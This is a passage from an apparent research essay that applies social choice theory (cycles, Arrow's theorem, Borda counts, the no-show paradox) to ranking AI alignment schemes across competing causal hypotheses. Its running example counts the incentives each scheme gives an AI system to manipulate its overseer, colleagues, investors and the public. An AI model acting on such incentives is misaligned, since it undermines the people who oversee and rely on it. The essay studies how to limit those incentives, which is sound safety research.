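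But majorities can form a cycle even when the graphs share most of their arrows. In the earlier example with two disputed arrows, the graphs could share a hundred others and the cycle would remain. Whether a cycle forms depends on whether the disputed arrows change the order of the schemes, and in what pattern.

### Ballots that cannot form a cycle

Social choice theorists have found several patterns of ballots that rule out cycles. The one that fits graphs most naturally is called single-crossing. A profile is single-crossing if the voters can be lined up so that, for each pair of candidates, their order on the ballots changes at most once along the line.

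For example, suppose the fund's forecasts influence the overseer, who influences colleagues, who influence investors, who influence the public. People don't want the system to manipulate any of them. Under every hypothesis, M's approval depends only on the overseer, and Q's later score depends on what the investors do. M therefore creates one harmful incentive, to influence the overseer, while Q creates three, to influence the overseer, the colleagues and the investors.

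The hypotheses differ only in how far the system's influence spreads and whether it gets back to the reviewers who supply R's feedback. The influence may never reach the reviewers, it may reach them through the overseer's colleagues, or it may spread to the public, whose opinions then also affect the ratings.

| What affects the reviewers | R's harmful incentives | Ballot, safest first |
|---|---|---|
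| Neither colleagues nor the public | none | R, M, Q |
| Colleagues | overseer, colleagues | M, R, Q |
| Colleagues and the public | overseer, colleagues, investors, public | M, Q, R |

As we go down the table, R drops below M once and below Q once, and M stays above Q. M beats R by two votes to one, R beats Q by two to one, and M beats Q by three to none. The majority ranking is therefore M, R, Q, which is the same as the middle hypothesis's ballot.

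With an odd number of single-crossing ballots, the middle ballot is always the majority ranking. If it puts A above B, so does every ballot on at least one side of it, because the order of A and B changes at most once across the ballots. That side and the middle ballot together make a majority.

The argument works whenever people can line up the hypotheses so that each one adds arrows to the one before, and the new arrows always count against the same scheme. That scheme can then only fall in the ranking, and the others keep their order. If the new arrows count against different schemes at different steps, the majority can again rank the schemes in a circle. This happens in the earlier example with two disputed arrows, where R falls to last place and then M does.

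The best-known restriction orders the candidates, rather than the voters, along a line. A profile is single-peaked if each voter has a favorite position on the line and likes candidates less the further they are from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black introduced the idea in 1948, and it suits questions like what the tax rate should be.

Alignment schemes might be ordered along the line by how long evaluators wait before scoring a forecast. A long wait lets evaluators check the forecast against what happened, but also gives it time to move markets and become self-fulfilling. Each hypothesis might imply a best waiting time, with schemes less safe the further they are from it. Ballots like these would require estimating how strong the incentives are, because set inclusion can't show that an incentive gradually weakens.

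If the ballots are single-peaked and odd in number, the Condorcet winner is the middle voter's favorite when voters are ordered by their favorites. But the full majority ranking may not match any ballot. Elkind and colleagues give an example with the ballots A, B, C, D; B, C, D, A; and C, B, A, D, for which the majority ranking is B, C, A, D. If the voters were graphs, the "robust" ranking would not be correct under any of the plausible hypotheses.

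Two other restrictions have simple meanings for graphs. A profile is group-separable if every set of schemes splits into two groups so that each ballot ranks one whole group above the other. R and M might form one group, since both depend on human judgment, while Q depends on later outcomes. Hypotheses could then differ about which group is safer and about the order within each group, but Q could never come between R and M. In the running example, Q comes between them under h₂.

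The other restriction requires the ballots to be nearly identical. Gordienko and colleagues show that if no two ballots disagree about more than one pair of schemes, all disagreements must be about the same pair, so the majority has only one comparison to settle. This would happen if all the disputed arrows affected the order of just two neighboring schemes.

All of these profiles satisfy a weaker condition called value restriction, which the economist Amartya Sen introduced in 1966. In every set of three schemes, at least one must never rank first, never rank second or never rank third among the three. For instance, it is enough for people to agree that R is never the most dangerous of the three, even if they agree on nothing else. In the running example, each scheme comes first once, second once and third once, so the condition fails.

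Value restriction holds exactly when no three ballots circle around three schemes. It is enough to prevent a cycle but isn't necessary, because other ballots can outvote the circular ones. Suppose two more hypotheses join h₁, h₂ and h₃, both with the ballot R, M, Q. R then beats M by four to one and Q by three to two, and M beats Q by four to one, so there is no cycle.

These guarantees mostly assume an odd number of voters. With an even number, ties can prevent a consistent ranking even though the strict majorities never form a circle. For example, if two ballots read B, A, C and two read C, B, A, then B ties with C and C ties with A, yet B beats A unanimously.

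The conditions also become harder to meet as the number of schemes grows. A value-restricted profile can contain at most four of the six possible orders of three schemes, and at most 45 of the 720 possible orders of six. *Are there any nicely structured preference profiles nearby?* (2015) reports that real elections almost never satisfy any of these restrictions exactly. A few hypotheses might satisfy them more easily than thousands of voters, especially if the hypotheses share most of their arrows.

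### Evidence from AI leaderboards

No one seems to have measured how often plausible graphs produce cycles. *Beyond Arrow* is the closest analogue, with performance metrics as the voters and AI models as the candidates. Gordienko and colleagues used published results on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, from HELM, a framework for testing language models. The models date from GPT-4's generation.

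Four of the six metrics measured accuracy and differed only in how strictly the model's answer had to match the correct one. The other two measured efficiency, as running time and output length. The researchers formed 42 sets of three to six metrics and 83 sets of three to nine models. Combining these with the 57 subjects gave 198,702 profiles. The researchers broke ties alphabetically and checked each profile for a consistent majority ranking. They also calculated how often random ballots, with the same numbers of models and metrics, would produce such a ranking.

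On formal logic, three metrics produced a cycle. The order was GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5 by accuracy; Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 by speed; and GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5 by brevity. This is the same pattern as the ballots under h₁, h₂ and h₃. In a separate search through many combinations of models and metrics, the researchers found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Yet few profiles produced a cycle. Majorities gave a consistent ranking in 93.7% of the profiles, compared with 66.6% for random ballots. The gap was widest for large sets of models. With three metrics and nine models, majorities gave a consistent ranking in 80% of the real profiles, compared with 14% of the random ones.

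The result depended heavily on whether the metrics measured the same thing. Among sets of three metrics, the figures were:

| Metrics | Profiles with a consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|
| Three accuracy metrics | 100% |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 99.94% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 80.84% |

The middle row is less reassuring than it looks because its two accuracy metrics nearly always agree. Together they form a majority, so the efficiency metric hardly ever affects the outcome. The majority ranking is consistent because it is nearly the same as the ranking from a single accuracy metric. The same could happen with graphs if two of three hypotheses were close variants of each other.

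Disagreement about the best model didn't always prevent a ranking. In 760 profiles, accuracy, speed and brevity each put a different model first, but a third of those profiles still satisfied at least one of the restrictions the researchers tested: single-peaked, group-separable and nearly identical ballots.

Gordienko and colleagues also looked at two collections of tests for classifiers, which are programs that sort data into categories. The metrics were accuracy and two kinds of robustness in the first collection, and accuracy, training time and running time in the second.

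| | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 63 | 80 |
| At least one restriction held | 17 | 4 |
| Consistent majority ranking | 51 | 40 |
| One classifier beat every other | 60 | 61 |

Majorities often gave a ranking even when none of the restrictions held. One classifier beat all the others more often than the whole ranking was consistent, which is encouraging for someone who only needs to choose one option. When no classifier beats all the others, the researchers suggest reporting a shortlist.

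The theorems carry over to graphs unchanged, since they depend only on the ballots and not on their source. The percentages don't, because the researchers could measure every model on every metric, whereas a graph's ballot depends on how someone identifies and compares the incentives. Set inclusion can also leave two schemes unranked, which never happens with numerical scores.

Voters that measure related things form fewer cycles, and this pattern probably carries over to causal hypotheses. Hypotheses that differ only in how far the system's influence spreads resemble the accuracy metrics. Hypotheses that differ about several unrelated things, such as how reviewers work, how overseers judge and how the evaluators calculate a score, are more like accuracy, speed and brevity. The running example is of this second kind. People may also list hypotheses because those hypotheses disagree with each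 other, which would make cycles more common than among hypotheses picked neutrally.

Fortunately, it is easy to check for a cycle once the ballots exist. With five schemes there are only ten pairs to compare.

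## Does Arrow's theorem apply to a set of causal graphs?

Pairwise majority voting sometimes ranks the schemes in a cycle, so anyone who always wants a ranking needs another rule. Arrow's theorem (1951) limits the properties that rule can have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), the theorem's conditions are not self-evident, and Arrow himself called them value judgments. Each condition must therefore be defended anew when the voters are causal graphs.

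### The theorem

For causal hypotheses that rank alignment schemes, the conditions are:

- Universal domain: the rule handles every logically possible profile. A ballot on three schemes can take 13 forms if ties are allowed, so three hypotheses allow 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles.
- Complete and transitive result: the rule orders or ties every pair of schemes. If it puts A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it puts A at least as high as C.
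- Weak Pareto: if every hypothesis ranks A strictly above B, so does the overall ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if each hypothesis orders A and B the same way in two profiles, the rule orders A and B the same way in both.
- Non-dictatorship: no hypothesis is a dictator. A dictator is a hypothesis whose strict rankings always reappear in the overall ranking, whatever the profile.

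By Arrow's theorem, no aggregation rule satisfies all five conditions when there are at least three schemes and a finite number of hypotheses. With only two schemes, pairwise majority satisfies them all.

Different voting rules violate different conditions of Arrow's theorem. Pairwise majority produces a cycle in the running example, so its result is not transitive. The Borda count violates independence. A rule that copies h₁'s ballot makes h₁ a dictator, and a rule that always lists the schemes alphabetically violates weak Pareto.

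### Why no rule can meet all five conditions

The proof, like the one in Grossi's lecture notes, uses decisive groups of hypotheses. A group is decisive if, whenever all its members rank one scheme above another, the overall ranking does too, regardless of the other ballots. Suppose a rule satisfies every condition except possibly non-dictatorship. By weak Pareto, the group of all hypotheses is decisive. The proof then shrinks this group, keeping it decisive, until only one hypothesis remains.

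The proof first shows that a group of hypotheses that can decide one pair of schemes can decide every pair. Suppose the overall ranking puts R above M whenever the group does and every other hypothesis ranks M above R. Now take a profile in which the group ranks R above M and M above Q, while every other hypothesis ranks M above both R and Q. The overall ranking puts R above M by assumption, and M above Q because every hypothesis does. By transitivity, it puts R above Q.

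The other hypotheses could have ordered R and Q in any way. By independence, only the order of R and Q on the ballots matters, so the group's ranking of R over Q prevails however the others rank them. In a similar profile, the group ranks Q, R, M and every other hypothesis puts R below both Q and M, so the group's ranking of Q over M also prevails. Repeating these two steps covers every pair, so the group is decisive.

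The next step shows that a decisive group with two or more members always contains a smaller decisive group. Split the group into two parts and consider this profile, which uses the three ballots of the running example:

| Hypotheses | Ballot |
|---|---|
| First part of the group | R, M, Q |
| Second part of the group | M, Q, R |
| Everyone else | Q, R, M |

The whole group ranks M above Q, so the overall ranking does too. If the overall ranking also puts R above Q, it agrees with the first part against all the other hypotheses, since only the first part ranks R above Q. Otherwise, it must put M above R, because M is above Q. It then agrees with the second part against all the other hypotheses, since only the second part ranks M above R. By independence, the overall ranking would agree with the same part on that pair whenever the same hypotheses were on each side. By the previous step, that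 part is decisive.

A finite group can only shrink so many times, so in the end a single hypothesis is decisive. That hypothesis is a dictator.

Universal domain matters because the proof uses specially chosen profiles, but the proof needs only three schemes whose order can vary freely. If a list of twenty schemes contains three like that, the theorem applies even if the order of the other seventeen is fixed.

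### Do people want these conditions for graphs?

Weak Pareto is easier to defend for hypotheses than for people. In 1970 Amartya Sen showed that it can conflict with giving each person a private sphere in which their own preferences prevail, but causal hypotheses have no such sphere. If every hypothesis ranks R above M and one of them is true, then R has the safer incentives whichever one it is, even if the reasons differ between hypotheses. The main danger is that the true hypothesis is missing from the list.

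There is also a good case for independence. Suppose researchers learn more about the later score that rewards Q, and Q moves up or down on several ballots. Nothing about R or M has changed, so it would be odd if the discovery reversed their order.

Still, Q's position can be informative. If a hypothesis ranks R, Q, M by set inclusion, M must have at least two more harmful incentives than R. If the order is R, M, Q instead, M may have only one more. The political theorist Gerry Mackie made a similar complaint about elections. In the 2000 US presidential race, independence would require ranking Gore and Bush without considering what voters thought of Nader, who was also on the ballot. With graphs, though, people don't need Q's position to compare R and M, because the diagrams already list the incentives of both.

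Independence also helps guard against manipulation. The person who derives a graph's ballot may prefer one of the schemes. Under a rule that violates independence, that person might reverse the order of R and M by slightly biasing a judgment about Q.

It is less clear whether the rule should have to satisfy non-dictatorship. If the evidence strongly favors one hypothesis, following its ballot may be sensible. A rule that follows the best-supported hypothesis and consults the next one only to break ties satisfies every condition except non-dictatorship. But it works poorly when support is spread out, because a hypothesis with 40% of the support would overrule two others that have 30% each and agree with one another.

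Requiring a complete and transitive result prevents arbitrary choices. In the running example, a developer might compare two of the schemes R, M and Q by majority and then compare the winner with the third. The third scheme always wins, so the choice would depend on which two were compared first. Requiring only strict comparisons to be transitive would avoid this, but Allan Gibbard showed that it leads to an oligarchy if the other conditions stay in place. Some group of hypotheses then prevails whenever its members agree, and each member can veto any ranking that contradicts its own.

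### A precedent from the philosophy of science

Of Arrow's conditions, universal domain has caused the most trouble outside elections. In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, Okasha (2011) applied Arrow's theorem to how scientists choose between theories. In place of voters, he used the five criteria listed by the philosopher Thomas Kuhn: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Scientists can rank the rival theories by each criterion, but they then have to combine the rankings.

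Kuhn thought that scientists could choose between theories in many reasonable ways, and that nothing singled out one of them as correct. Okasha argued that Arrow's conditions suit theory choice, and that if so, there is no acceptable way to choose. Similarly, a robust ranking of alignment schemes would be arbitrary on Kuhn's view and impossible on the view that Okasha drew from Arrow.

Michael Morreau replied that the criteria cannot rank the theories in every possible way. Whether one theory is simpler than another is a fact about the two theories that no new data could change, so simplicity can rank them in only one way. It makes no sense to require a rule to handle profiles that could never arise.

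Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, illustrates this with a model called Toy Science. A theory is a set of possible worlds, the ways things could be if the theory were true. Theories are judged by how close these worlds come to the ones the data allow, and by simplicity, which depends on how complex a theory requires the world to be. One example has seven theories and 511 possible bodies of data, so at most 511 profiles can arise, whereas universal domain would require a rule to handle 2,236,627,849 profiles.

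Logic also rules out some ballots. A theory can never fit the data better than a weaker theory it implies, because any world that fits the stronger theory also fits the weaker one.

In *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, Okasha (2015) accepted that universal domain fails if some criteria are rigid in this way, but he pointed out that Arrow's other conditions can also conflict on much smaller domains. *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, by Le Breton and Weymark, surveys research on this question for economic problems. To show that theory choice avoids the conflict, someone would have to find a rule that satisfies the other conditions on the profiles that can arise.

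Okasha did not know whether such a rule exists when one criterion is rigid and another can rank the theories in any way. John Weymark gave him a partial answer. If neither criterion ever ties two theories, some rule satisfies the other conditions, but a single criterion decides at least one pair among any three theories by itself. The debate has continued, most recently in Boyer-Kassem's *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading* (2026).

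### A fixed list of hypotheses has only one profile

The rankings given by causal hypotheses are even more rigid than those given by criteria for theories. Under set inclusion, the arrows of h₁ fix its ballot. Changing the arrows could change the ballot, but the result would be a different hypothesis. Susan Hurley argued in 1985 that universal domain does not suit moral values either, because a value's ranking of the options, unlike a person's, cannot change.

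A fixed list of hypotheses and schemes therefore yields a single profile, provided people agree on how to derive the ballots. Arrow's theorem then rules out very little. In the running example, the overall ranking R, Q, M satisfies every condition except universal domain. It is complete and transitive, and it matches no hypothesis's ballot, so no hypothesis is a dictator. Weak Pareto holds trivially because the three hypotheses never all agree on which of two schemes is better. Independence also holds trivially because it compares profiles, and there is only one.

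Yet the ranking R, Q, M is hard to defend as a summary of the ballots, because it contradicts two of the three majorities. The ranking R, M, Q contradicts only one, but it violates non-dictatorship because it is h₁'s ballot.

This is a reason to drop non-dictatorship when there is only one profile. Aanund Hylland pointed out in 1986 that one person may happen to be on the winning side of every question in a perfectly democratic process. In the earlier example in which influence spread from the overseer to the public, the majority ranking matched the middle hypothesis's ballot. Arrow's definition would make that hypothesis a dictator, even though majority voting produced the ranking.

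Someone could still argue that a hypothesis can change its ballot. Okasha notes that a scientific theory can change somewhat and remain the same theory. People might identify h₁ by its central claim, that reviewers follow a fixed checklist, and leave its other arrows open to revision. R would have no harmful incentives under h₁ whatever those other arrows were, so h₁ would never rank another scheme above R. Likewise, h₂ would never rank another scheme above M, and h₃ would never rank another above Q.

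Many profiles would then be possible, but Arrow's impossibility result would still not follow. The graphs could never unanimously rank one scheme above another, so any rule would satisfy weak Pareto. A rule that always declared a three-way tie would satisfy every condition except universal domain. That rule would be useless, so avoiding Arrow's impossibility result is not enough to give a developer a good ranking.

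### Why a rule might have to handle other profiles

A developer may want to adopt a standing policy before anyone knows which hypotheses will look plausible. For example, three research teams might each submit the causal hypothesis they find most plausible, and the developer could combine the ballots by a fixed rule. Each place in the profile then belongs to a team instead of a particular hypothesis.

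In the pension-fund example, a team could submit any of the 64 graphs that the six disputed arrows allow. These graphs can produce all 13 possible ballots on the three schemes, so universal domain is a reasonable requirement and Arrow's theorem applies in full. Non-dictatorship also makes more sense here, because it stops the developer from always following the same team.

How the schemes work can narrow the domain. Suppose scheme A rewards the system only for the overseer's approval, while scheme B rewards it for the same approval plus a later score. Every path to A's reward also leads to part of B's reward, so B has all of A's harmful incentives on every graph, and no team could submit a graph that ranks B as safer. This resembles Morreau's point about logically stronger theories. If B also has an extra harmful incentive on every plausible graph, all the ballots rank A above B, which rules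 out a majority cycle of A, B and any third scheme.

Even a developer with a fixed list has some reason to consider other profiles, because a graph may be missing an arrow. To see how much that mistake would matter, the developer has to apply the rule to the ballots that a corrected graph would produce. The rule therefore has to handle similar profiles, but not every possible one.

Independence requires results to match across profiles, and handling several profiles does not by itself justify that requirement. The economist Ian Little objected in 1952 that if people's tastes changed, the new ranking need not resemble the old one in any particular way. This objection is weaker against a standing policy, because if a team revises only its view of Q and M then falls below R, the people who proposed M can fairly ask why.

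### Schemes that nobody has proposed yet

A standing policy might also have to rank future schemes. Arrow's theorem assumes a fixed set of options, so it does not cover this case directly. It is still relevant, because a policy that cannot handle every profile of rankings of three fixed schemes will not do better when the schemes can also change.

Morreau advises against covering new schemes by treating R, M and Q as labels that can stand for different schemes on different occasions, because this changes what the conditions mean. Independence would then require treating different pairs of schemes alike, whereas Arrow's version only requires treating the same pair consistently.

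Morreau prefers to state the stronger condition openly, under its usual name, neutrality. A rule is neutral if it depends only on the pattern of the ballots and not on which schemes are involved. For example, suppose h₁ and h₃ rank A above B and C above D, while h₂ ranks B above A and D above C. A neutral rule must then rank A and B the same way as C and D.

Neutrality makes an impossibility theorem possible even when the ballots hardly vary. Morreau calls a domain rich if every possible pattern of ballots on three options occurs somewhere in it, though not necessarily with the same three options each time. He proved that with a finite number of criteria and a rich domain, no rule satisfies neutrality, weak Pareto and non-dictatorship. (The result is still a complete and transitive ranking.)

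His example of a rich domain has twelve theories in four groups of three. The simplicity ranking of all twelve is fixed, but it orders each group in a different pattern: all three tied, two tied for first, two tied for last, or no ties. The data can order the three theories in any group in all 13 possible ways. Every combination of a simplicity pattern and a data ordering therefore occurs somewhere in the domain, even with the simplicity ranking fixed.

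A single profile of graphs could be rich in the same way, but only with a long list of schemes. With three hypotheses, the ballots on three schemes can form 380 patterns, if patterns that differ only in the schemes' names count as one. Fourteen schemes contain only 364 sets of three, so a rich profile needs at least 15 schemes. If no ballot contains ties, there are 36 patterns, and a rich profile needs at least eight schemes. A developer choosing among three or four schemes has far too few. Over the years, though, a policy might be applied to many more schemes, and plausible hypotheses might order them in many of these patterns.

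### Impossibility with a single profile

In 1976, Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, proved versions of Arrow's theorem that apply to a single profile. They were responding to economists who thought that only people's actual preferences mattered. Independence requires nothing when there is only one profile, so these theorems use neutrality instead and also require the ballots to disagree in certain ways.

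*Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (Feldman and Serrano, 2008) gives a short version for two voters. Its diversity condition requires three options such that both voters rank the first above the second but disagree about how each compares with the third. Hypotheses h₁ and h₃ meet this condition with the ballots R, M, Q and Q, R, M. Both ballots rank R as safer than M, but Q is last on h₁'s and first on h₃'s.

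By weak Pareto, R must be above M overall. Since h₁ puts Q below both R and M, and h₃ puts Q above both, neutrality requires that R and M both be above Q overall, both be below it, or both tie with it. They can't both tie with Q, because R is above M. The overall ranking is therefore h₁'s ballot if both are above Q and h₃'s if both are below, so one of the two hypotheses is a dictator.

Every other result breaks some condition:

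| Overall result for h₁ and h₃ | Condition it violates |
|---|---|
| R above M, with Q tied with both | Transitivity |
| All three tied | Weak Pareto |
| R, Q, M | Neutrality |
| R, M, Q or Q, R, M | Non-dictatorship |

Pairwise majority gives the first result. Feldman and Serrano also need a stronger Pareto condition to cover profiles in which a hypothesis ties some schemes. This condition ranks A above B if at least one hypothesis ranks A above B and none ranks B above A.

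How much this matters for graphs depends on neutrality, which the economist Paul Samuelson ridiculed with an example. Two people each want as many of 100 chocolates as possible. If the first person has them all, it seems better to give one to the second. The first person opposes this and the second favors it. They would split the same way over giving the second person all 100 instead of any smaller number. Neutrality requires the same verdict whenever people split the same way, so it implies that the second person should get every chocolate.

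Feldman and Serrano answer that society could call the first transfer neither better nor worse. They add that majority voting satisfies neutrality, as does any other procedure that only counts the voters on each side of a pair. Rejecting neutrality would mean rejecting all these procedures.

When the voters are graphs, there is a good reason to reject neutrality, because the incentives behind two identical splits may differ. Compared with Q, R avoids two harmful incentives if h₁ is true, on the overseer's preferences (P) and the wider world (W), and adds only one, on P, if h₃ is true. M avoids only one if h₁ is true and adds two if h₃ is true, so the case for M over Q is weaker than the case for R over Q.

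Suppose the two hypotheses are equally plausible and each incentive is equally bad wherever it occurs. Adding up the harms under both hypotheses gives R one P, Q one P and one W, and M two Ps and one W. The order from least to most harmful is R, Q, M, however bad P and W are relative to each other. This ranking violates neutrality because it uses information that the ballots leave out. It also requires comparing harms across hypotheses, which can't be done from the ballots alone.

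### Counting three or more hypotheses equally

Feldman and Serrano's conditions guarantee an impossibility for two voters, but not for larger groups. In their example with three people and four options, majority voting satisfies every condition. Their theorem for larger groups therefore assumes more diverse ballots and a stronger form of neutrality, under which extra support for an option can never hurt it.

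In the running example, neutrality alone places no constraint on the three comparisons (R with M, M with Q, and Q with R), because a different pair of hypotheses forms the majority in each. A developer may also want to count the hypotheses equally, so that it does not matter which two form the majority. All three comparisons must then come out the same way. Unless they are all ties, this creates a cycle.

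A fourth scheme can turn this tie into an impossibility. Let S be a slightly worse version of R, which comes immediately below R on every ballot:

| Hypothesis | Ballot |
|---|---|
| h₁ | R, S, M, Q |
| h₂ | M, Q, R, S |
| h₃ | Q, R, S, M |

R, M and Q must tie for the same reason as before. S, M and Q also form a cycle, so they must tie too. R and S therefore both tie with M, so they tie with each other. But every hypothesis ranks R above S, so by weak Pareto R must rank higher. Even with just three hypotheses and four schemes, then, no complete and transitive ranking can satisfy weak Pareto while depending only on how many hypotheses rank each scheme above each other scheme.

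This result matters more for graphs than Arrow's original theorem does because it doesn't require hypothetical profiles. It also doesn't require non-dictatorship, a condition that makes little sense when there is only one profile. A developer who ranks schemes only by counting the graphs' votes can encounter the problem with a short list of real schemes.

### Infinitely many hypotheses

Arrow's proof repeatedly splits a group of hypotheses until one is left, which is guaranteed to happen only if the group is finite. A fixed set of variables allows only finitely many graphs, but there are infinitely many hypotheses if each one also specifies how strong an effect is. For instance, there could be one hypothesis for each possible strength, from 0 to 1, of the effect of the overseer's preferences on approval.

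In 1970 Peter Fishburn proved that with infinitely many voters, some rules satisfy all of Arrow's conditions. Kirman and Sondermann (1972), in *Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators*, showed that although no single voter is a dictator under these rules, arbitrarily small groups of voters can still be decisive.

Whenever we divide the hypotheses into two groups, exactly one group is decisive, meaning that when its members agree, the overall ranking follows them regardless of the other hypotheses. Suppose we divide the hypotheses into those with an effect below one half and those with an effect of one half or more. One of these groups is decisive, and if we split that group's range in half, one of the halves is decisive too. After ten divisions, the decisive group covers less than a thousandth of the original range, and after twenty it covers less than a millionth.

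Even infinitely many hypotheses can cast only finitely many different ballots. With three schemes there are at most 13, so the hypotheses fall into no more than 13 groups whose members cast identical ballots. Exactly one of these groups is decisive, and the overall ranking copies its ballot except perhaps where that ballot has ties. The decisive group could contain almost none of the plausible hypotheses.

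Such a rule is also hard to describe. The early proofs showed that these rules exist without constructing one. Mihara's *Arrow's Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible invisible dictators* later gave a concrete example, but computing the rule's results requires an "oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary program can. Adding more hypotheses therefore does not avoid Arrow's theorem.

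### What the theorem leaves open

Arrow's theorem is a serious obstacle to a standing policy that accepts any graphs the teams submit and uses only the resulting ballots. The policy's designer has to choose which of the theorem's conditions to give up. If the teams' graphs are likely to differ in an orderly way, such as only in how far the system's influence spreads, the designer can give up universal domain and use pairwise majority. The policy then needs a backup rule in case the majority preferences form a cycle.

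Arrow's theorem does not prevent a ranking for a fixed list of hypotheses, but it does not help in choosing one. The designer has to decide what information should count. Comparing the incentives would use the most information, but it would require judging how bad each one is. The Borda count avoids that judgment by using only the ballots, but it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

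In the example with four schemes, R, M and Q tie under the Borda count before S joins the list. Afterward, R has six points, Q five, M four and S three. Adding S, a slightly worse version of R, has moved R into first place even though nobody has learned anything new about R, M or Q.

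## Do Borda counting and majority voting choose different schemes?

They can, even when the majorities form no cycle. Suppose there are five equally plausible hypotheses. Three have the same harmful incentives and ballot as h₁, which ranks the schemes R, M, Q. The other two match h₂, which ranks them M, Q, R. The table shows how many hypotheses rank each scheme above each rival:

| Scheme | Above R | Above M | Above Q | Borda points |
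|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| M | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| Q | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

R beats each rival by three votes to two, so it wins under majority voting. M wins under the Borda count, which adds up each scheme's votes across all the pairwise contests, because its unanimous win over Q more than makes up for its narrow loss to R.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) face the same choice in *Moral Uncertainty*, where they ask what someone should do when unsure which moral theory is right. Their voters are the moral theories. They imagine a tennis tournament in which one player narrowly wins every match, while another loses narrowly to that player and beats everyone else by a wide margin. Majority voting would choose the first player, and the Borda count would choose the second, who won the most points. They don't find it obvious which is right, though they end up defending the Borda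 count.

### How a worse scheme can change the winner

Every hypothesis ranks Q below M, so nobody would build Q while M is available. Yet if the developer takes Q off the list, R wins the Borda count with three points to M's two.

Arrow's independence condition compares different sets of rankings of the same schemes, so removing Q doesn't quite violate it. Borda counting does violate it if Q stays on the list and the last two hypotheses change their rankings from M, Q, R to M, R, Q. All five hypotheses still order R and M as before, but R now beats M by eight points to seven.

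The problem gets worse as people propose more schemes. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, shows that adding enough slightly worse versions of an option lets the Borda count overturn any majority against it, however large. Suppose the list contains R, M and k worse versions of M, which rank directly below M on every ballot. A hypothesis that ranks R first puts it one point ahead of M. A hypothesis that ranks M first puts it k + 1 points ahead of R, because all the worse versions come between them. If a share p of the hypotheses rank M first and the rest rank R first, M wins when

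p(k + 1) > 1 − p, which is the same as p > 1/(k + 2).

In the five-hypothesis profile, Q is the only worse version of M, so M needs just over a third of the hypotheses, and it has two fifths (p = 2/5). With nine worse versions, a tenth of the hypotheses would be enough.

Lists like this could easily arise in alignment research. If a developer listed Farquhar and colleagues' six versions of MONA as separate schemes, the safest could beat R with the support of only 15% of the hypotheses. Someone who wanted M to win could also propose weak versions of it.

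Nehring allows that a new option's position may sometimes be informative. M's success against new options unrelated to it might count slightly in its favor, but if the new options are plainly M with something removed, their rankings on the ballots were predictable and should change nothing.

Under the three hypotheses that match h₁, M has one harmful incentive and R has none. Under the two that match h₂, R has two and M has none. Across all five hypotheses, R has four and M has three, so M is the better choice if all these incentives are equally bad. With Q on the list, the Borda count picks M because each step down a ballot happens to add exactly one incentive. If Q is removed, the Borda count picks R instead, even though the incentives of R and M haven't changed.

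### The case for the Borda count

Peyton Young proved in 1974 that the Borda count is the only way of choosing winners that satisfies four conditions:

- Relabeling the schemes relabels the winners and changes nothing else.
- If there is only one hypothesis, its top scheme wins.
- If two separate groups of hypotheses have at least one winner in common, the winners for the combined group are exactly the ones they share.
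- If every pair of schemes ties by majority, all the schemes tie.

Majority voting violates the third condition, consistency. Suppose one group has three hypotheses, with the ballots M, R, Q; M, R, Q; and R, M, Q. M wins under either rule. A second group has six hypotheses, two casting each ballot in the running example's cycle, so it gives no reason to prefer any scheme. By consistency, M should win when the groups are combined. But under majority voting, R beats both M and Q by five to four. The Borda count still picks M, with 11 points to R's 10 and Q's 6.

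The fourth condition, cancellation, is easier to question. Suppose one hypothesis ranks the schemes R, M, Q and another ranks them Q, M, R. Every pair ties, so cancellation requires a three-way tie, but a cautious developer might choose M because it is never the least safe. MacAskill and colleagues reply that they favor risk neutrality when theories supply numbers and see no reason to change that when theories supply only rankings. A developer who worries most about the worst case may disagree. Majority voting also produces a three-way tie here, however, so this objection is not a reason to prefer it.

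The economist Eric Maskin has defended the Borda count by weakening Arrow's independence axiom. As Sana, Wells and colleagues explain in *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms* (2025), Maskin's condition lets the overall order of two candidates depend on how many others each voter ranks between them, as well as on which one the voter prefers. The reasoning is that a voter who ranks many candidates between A and B probably cares more about the difference. The Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with some others.

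This reasoning is partly safer with graphs than with people, because under set inclusion each scheme between M and R adds at least one harmful incentive to the gap. But M and R can be adjacent on a ballot without being close. R could have ten more harmful incentives than M and still be ranked next to it if nobody had proposed a scheme in between.

### When more evidence for a graph backfires

MacAskill and colleagues argue against majority voting mainly because it can violate a condition they call updating consistency. Suppose a hypothesis ranks A above B, and so does the overall ranking. If people then become more confident in that hypothesis, and less confident in all the others by the same proportion, A should stay above B. For a developer, this means that evidence for a graph should never cause a switch to a scheme that is less safe if the graph is true.

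The Borda count satisfies this condition because every ballot gives more points to the schemes it ranks higher. Majority voting can fail it. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with at least four options and enough voters, any rule that always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one will sometimes give a voter a worse result for voting than for staying at home. This is called the no-show paradox.

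Moulin's proof works with these ballots on four schemes:

| Ballot | Hypotheses at first | Hypotheses later |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 5 | 5 |
| D, A, B, C | 3 | 3 |
| D, A, C, B | 3 | 3 |
| B, C, D, A | 4 | 4 |
| C, D, B, A | 0 | 4 |

Suppose a rule always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one and never produces the paradox. Then it can't pick a scheme X if some scheme Y beats X by a larger margin than any scheme beats Y. Suppose it did pick X, and we added just enough hypotheses ranking X first and Y second for Y to overturn all its losses. X was already winning and is first on all the new ballots, so X must still win, because the rule never produces the paradox. But Y still beats X, because its margin over X was larger than any of its losses. (With an odd number of ballots, all margins are odd, so a larger margin is larger by at least two, which leaves room for the extra ballots.)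 Y now beats every other scheme, so the rule must pick Y, which is a contradiction.

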